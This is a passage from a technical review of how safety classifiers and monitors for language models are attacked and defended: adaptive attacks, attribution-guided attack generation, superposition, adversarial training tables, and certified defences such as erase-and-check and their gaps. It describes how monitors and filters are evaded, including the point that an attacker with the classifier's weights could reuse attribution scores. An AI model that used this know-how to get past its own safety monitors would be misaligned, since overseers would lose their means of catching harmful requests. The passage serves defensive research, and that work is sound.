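Suppose the classifier in the opening example has 500 weak features, and the operator discovers the 41 that an attacker used. Setting their weights to zero brings the attacked request back to a score of 2.0. The explanation was correct and the repair stops the old attack, so a test on stored attacks would show complete success. But 459 weak features remain, and an attacker can use any 41 of them to the same effect.

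This is why researchers insist on adaptive evaluation, in which the attacker searches again after each repair. Repairs in computer vision have often failed such tests. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) cites several cases, including a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial images. For language models, *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) reports that attacks aimed at a monitor built on an interpretability measure evaded it completely. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) accepts that its tests cannot establish security because the attacks were not adapted to the defence.

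By this standard, silencing attention heads in toxicity classifiers remains untested. Fomin's removal of shortcut features did not even improve results on unfamiliar datasets. Red-teaming of Anthropic's probe-based system was closer to an adaptive test because the attackers could keep adjusting their attacks, but they could not see the probe's score.

Explanations can also reduce the computation an attacker needs to find adversarial prompts. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, scored each MLP neuron in a classifier by its activation times its gradient, much as attribution patching does. They dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of the neurons and used the smaller copy to generate attacks for training, which cut the computation per training step by about 20%. Attacks succeeded against the resulting classifier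 33% of the time, compared with 26% when the full model had generated the training attacks. When the researchers dropped neurons at random instead, attacks succeeded 95% of the time, because the copy no longer produced useful attacks for training. The attribution scores had therefore identified neurons that attacks depend on. An attacker with the classifier's weights could use the same method.

Keeping explanations secret gives only limited protection. Ilyas and colleagues found that attacks on one image classifier transfer more often to network designs that learn similar non-robust features, so an attacker may be able to study a public model instead of the deployed one.

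### The case that interpretability and robustness go together

A more optimistic view is that the properties that make a network hard to interpret also make it easy to fool. The main candidate is superposition, the overlap between feature directions that sparse autoencoders try to undo. If feature *i* has the direction vᵢ and the strength aᵢ, reading feature *j* from the hidden state gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i

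The sum is called interference. It is small on ordinary text because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 41 unrelated features each have a dot product of −0.05 with the harm direction, activating them all at strength 1 lowers the reading by 2.05. Superposition could therefore produce the weak features in the opening example, even if nothing in the training data linked them to harmlessness.

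*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that very small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack as superposition formed, although the researchers were reluctant to extend this to real models. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues calculated the best attack on such networks from the directions of their features. Attacks found by a search program pointed almost the same way as the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random changes score about 0. As the feature directions of different networks became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. They also found the predicted structure in attacks on image classifiers. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not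 necessary, so removing it would not guarantee robustness.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, also tested whether making a network more robust reduces superposition. Training small networks on attacked inputs did reduce it. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstructed the hidden states of more robust versions more accurately, which suggests less superposition. Attacked images also activated more SAE features than ordinary ones. In the last group of layers, the stronger of two attacks raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, but the weaker one hardly changed it.

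Gorton and Lewis had no way to reduce superposition directly in a real network, so they could not test whether that alone would make it robust. If superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, making a network more robust will also reduce the number of features it can represent. A sparse autoencoder separates the features for an analyst to read, but it does not avoid this tradeoff, because the classifier still computes with the overlapping features.

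Robust models also tend to have clearer attributions. Ilyas and colleagues cite earlier work in which the gradients of robust image classifiers looked more meaningful to people, and they derive the effect for a simple case with two classes centred at μ and −μ. If μ = (1, 0.2) and the two input numbers have variances of 1 and 0.01, the most accurate classifier divides each part of μ by its variance, which gives the weights (1, 20). Its gradient depends almost entirely on the second number, although the classes lie much further apart on the first. Robust training has the same effect as making the variances larger and more alike. With a moderate setting in the researchers' formula, the weights become about (0.69, 0.66), and the angle between the gradient and μ, which gives the direction between the class centres, falls from 76° to 32°.

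Here, too, the clearer explanation results from robustness, so an operator cannot make a classifier robust by computing a clearer explanation of it.

The strongest practical argument for interpretability is that it finds failures ordinary testing misses. For instance, inspecting the features of Anthropic's biology classifiers revealed a formatting cue that ordinary test sets could not. In the opening example, ordinary requests would rarely contain 41 weak features at once, so a test might never reveal the problem, but an analyst who listed the weights would see it immediately. However, finding one weakness does not show how many are left.

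### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a classifier more robust without requiring anyone to understand the weakness. For each training example, a search looks for the change that most increases the classifier's error, and training then adjusts the weights θ to classify the changed example correctly:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here ℓ is the loss. In the opening example, the search would add the weak features because they lower the score, and training would shrink their weights.

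Searching for adversarial tokens is slow because the search cannot move from one token to another in small steps. Latent adversarial training therefore changes the hidden states at one layer, where the search can follow the gradient. He et al. compared several versions of this method on Llama-3.1-8B, which they had trained to classify film reviews. They attacked the defended classifier directly, adding either random tokens or an optimised suffix to its input.

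| What the training attack changes | Accuracy on ordinary reviews | Random-token attacks that succeed | Optimised attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no adversarial training) | 98% | 93% | 97% |
| Tokens | 100% | 8% | 58% |
| Embeddings | 98% | 1% | 8% |
| Hidden states | 95% | 0% | 2% |
| Hidden states, low-cost version | 98% | 5% | 15% |

Training on hidden states gave the best protection, and each step took less than a twentieth of the computation needed to train on tokens. But it lowered accuracy by three points, and optimised attacks still succeeded 10% and 14% of the time on two smaller models. A lightweight version proposed by He and colleagues trains only 0.0066% as many parameters as the model contains.

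The lightweight version also shows why a defence has to cover more than the token the classifier reads. On a smaller model, optimised attacks succeeded 61% of the time when only the last token was protected, and 26% of the time when the last 20 were. Attention carries the disturbance from the other added tokens to the one the classifier reads, as in the BERT-type safety classifiers described earlier.

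In *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024) applied adversarial training to small safety filters. They changed the last hidden state and retrained only the part of the network after it, which took about a quarter to a third of the usual GPU time. The table shows how many harmful prompts the filters still detected after an attack added an optimised suffix.

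| Filter | AdvBench, ordinary training | AdvBench, last hidden state | HH-RLHF, ordinary training | HH-RLHF, last hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0% | 100% | 26.4% | 51.6% |
| RoBERTa | 0% | 99.2% | 0.3% | 96.8% |
| DistilBERT | 0% | 97.5% | 6.5% | 39.5% |

Accuracy without an attack changed by no more than half a point. The problem looks solved on AdvBench, a collection of blunt harmful requests, but two of the three filters still missed about half or more of the attacked prompts on HH-RLHF, a broader set of conversations. An operator who tested only on AdvBench would have badly overestimated the protection.

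These experiments cover only one kind of adversarial prompt, added suffixes. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a guard model based on Qwen3Guard against a wider range. An attacking program repeatedly disguises each prompt while keeping its intent, until the guard mislabels it or the program reaches a limit. The program disguises both harmful and harmless prompts, which should help avoid the false positives that Karne found after one-sided training.

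Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness to attacks that the training search did not find, so it needs testing with adaptive attacks as much as any other defence.

### Certificates for word substitutions

A certificate is a proof that no edit in a defined set can change the classifier's label. For text, *CluCERT* (2025) defines a certified radius *d*, which means that an attacker cannot change the label by changing up to *d* tokens. The opening example has a similar but simple certificate, since adding up to 39 weak features cannot bring the score down to 0.

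Jia and colleagues certified larger networks with interval bounds. For each word, they took the vectors of all its permitted substitutes and found the lowest and highest value at each position. They then calculated the range of values each later layer could produce. Suppose one word contributes between 0.9 and 1.2 to the score, depending on the substitute, another contributes between 0.7 and 1.2, and the constant is −0.4. The score is then at least 1.2, so the classifier flags every combination, and nobody has to test them separately.

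The bounds can be much too wide, because the method forgets how quantities depend on each other. If *u* lies between 0 and 1, then *u* − *u* is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their networks to keep the bounds narrow. These are the results for a small convolutional network that classified film reviews:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
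|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random substitutions added to the data | – | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the values in the last two columns, because an attack may miss some errors and a bound may overcount them. For the network trained with interval bounds, those values are less than a point apart. This training lowered ordinary accuracy by eight points and took two to four times as long.

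This method does not scale to the networks that now serve as classifiers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) found that on BERT the intervals grow exponentially with depth and become too loose to use. An alternative, randomised smoothing, classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a majority vote. A small edit changes the mix of copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large majority. Image classifiers use continuous noise to alter the copies, but *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that such noise is not well defined for tokens. *SAFER* (2020) swaps words for synonyms instead, and certified 87.35% accuracy with BERT on film reviews. On the same data, ordinary BERT was 91% accurate without an attack and 20.1% under attack.

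The certificate holds only for SAFER's own list of synonyms, a limit that the 87.35% figure alone does not show. When Altinisik and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier defended by SAFER, also on film reviews, its accuracy fell to between 30.7% and 41.4%, less than half the certified figure. This is most likely because their attacks used substitutions outside the list.

### Certificates for added text

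Kumar and colleagues' erase-and-check method defends against text that an attacker adds to a harmful request. It deletes up to *d* tokens from the end of the prompt, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on the original and each shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the method flags the prompt.

If an attacker adds at most *d* tokens to the end of a request P, one of the shortened versions that the method checks is P itself. So if the filter flags P alone, the method flags P with any such addition. The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on unmodified requests. This was 92% for a filter based on Llama 2 and 100% for a DistilBERT filter tested on 120 requests.

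The same argument works for tokens added elsewhere, but the number of versions grows quickly. For a 30-token prompt and up to six added tokens, the counts are:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 166 |
| Scattered anywhere | 768,212 |

With DistilBERT on one GPU, checking for two scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds per prompt, and checking for six took 28 seconds.

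Every extra check also adds a chance of a false positive. If each of 21 checks had an independent 0.1% chance of flagging a harmless prompt, the method would flag about 2% of harmless prompts. When Kumar and colleagues allowed for 20 tokens at the end, the Llama 2 version flagged 3% of harmless prompts and the DistilBERT version flagged 2%. Anthropic's deployed system flags about 0.05% of all traffic, so a false-positive rate of 2% or 3% would be far too high for a router that checks every request.

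Kumar and colleagues do not certify that harmless prompts stay unflagged, because they see little reason for a user to make a safe prompt look harmful. That reasoning is weaker for a routing classifier that also reads files and search results, because someone other than the user could plant text in them to trigger a fallback.

A faster version of the method uses an attribution technique, occlusion, as a defence. It finds the token whose removal raises the harm score most, deletes it and repeats. With nine rounds, it caught more than 94% of attacked prompts in under 0.06 seconds each and flagged fewer than 4% of safe ones. But this version has no certificate, and the researchers optimised the attacks against the filter alone, so an attacker who adapted to the deletions might do better.

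Newer certificates cover more kinds of input, but the permitted changes can still be tiny. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) certifies a safety classifier against simultaneous changes to text and images. It reports the image results for a text budget of one, the smallest nonzero budget.

None of these certificates covers a harmful request that has been rewritten from scratch. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, point out that erase-and-check then has nothing to erase, so its guarantee does not apply. Young's professional-sounding prompts and the indirect requests in Karne's study are examples. Certifying a classifier against such requests would require defining the set of all requests with the same harmful aim, and the classifier is already failing to identify which requests belong in that set.
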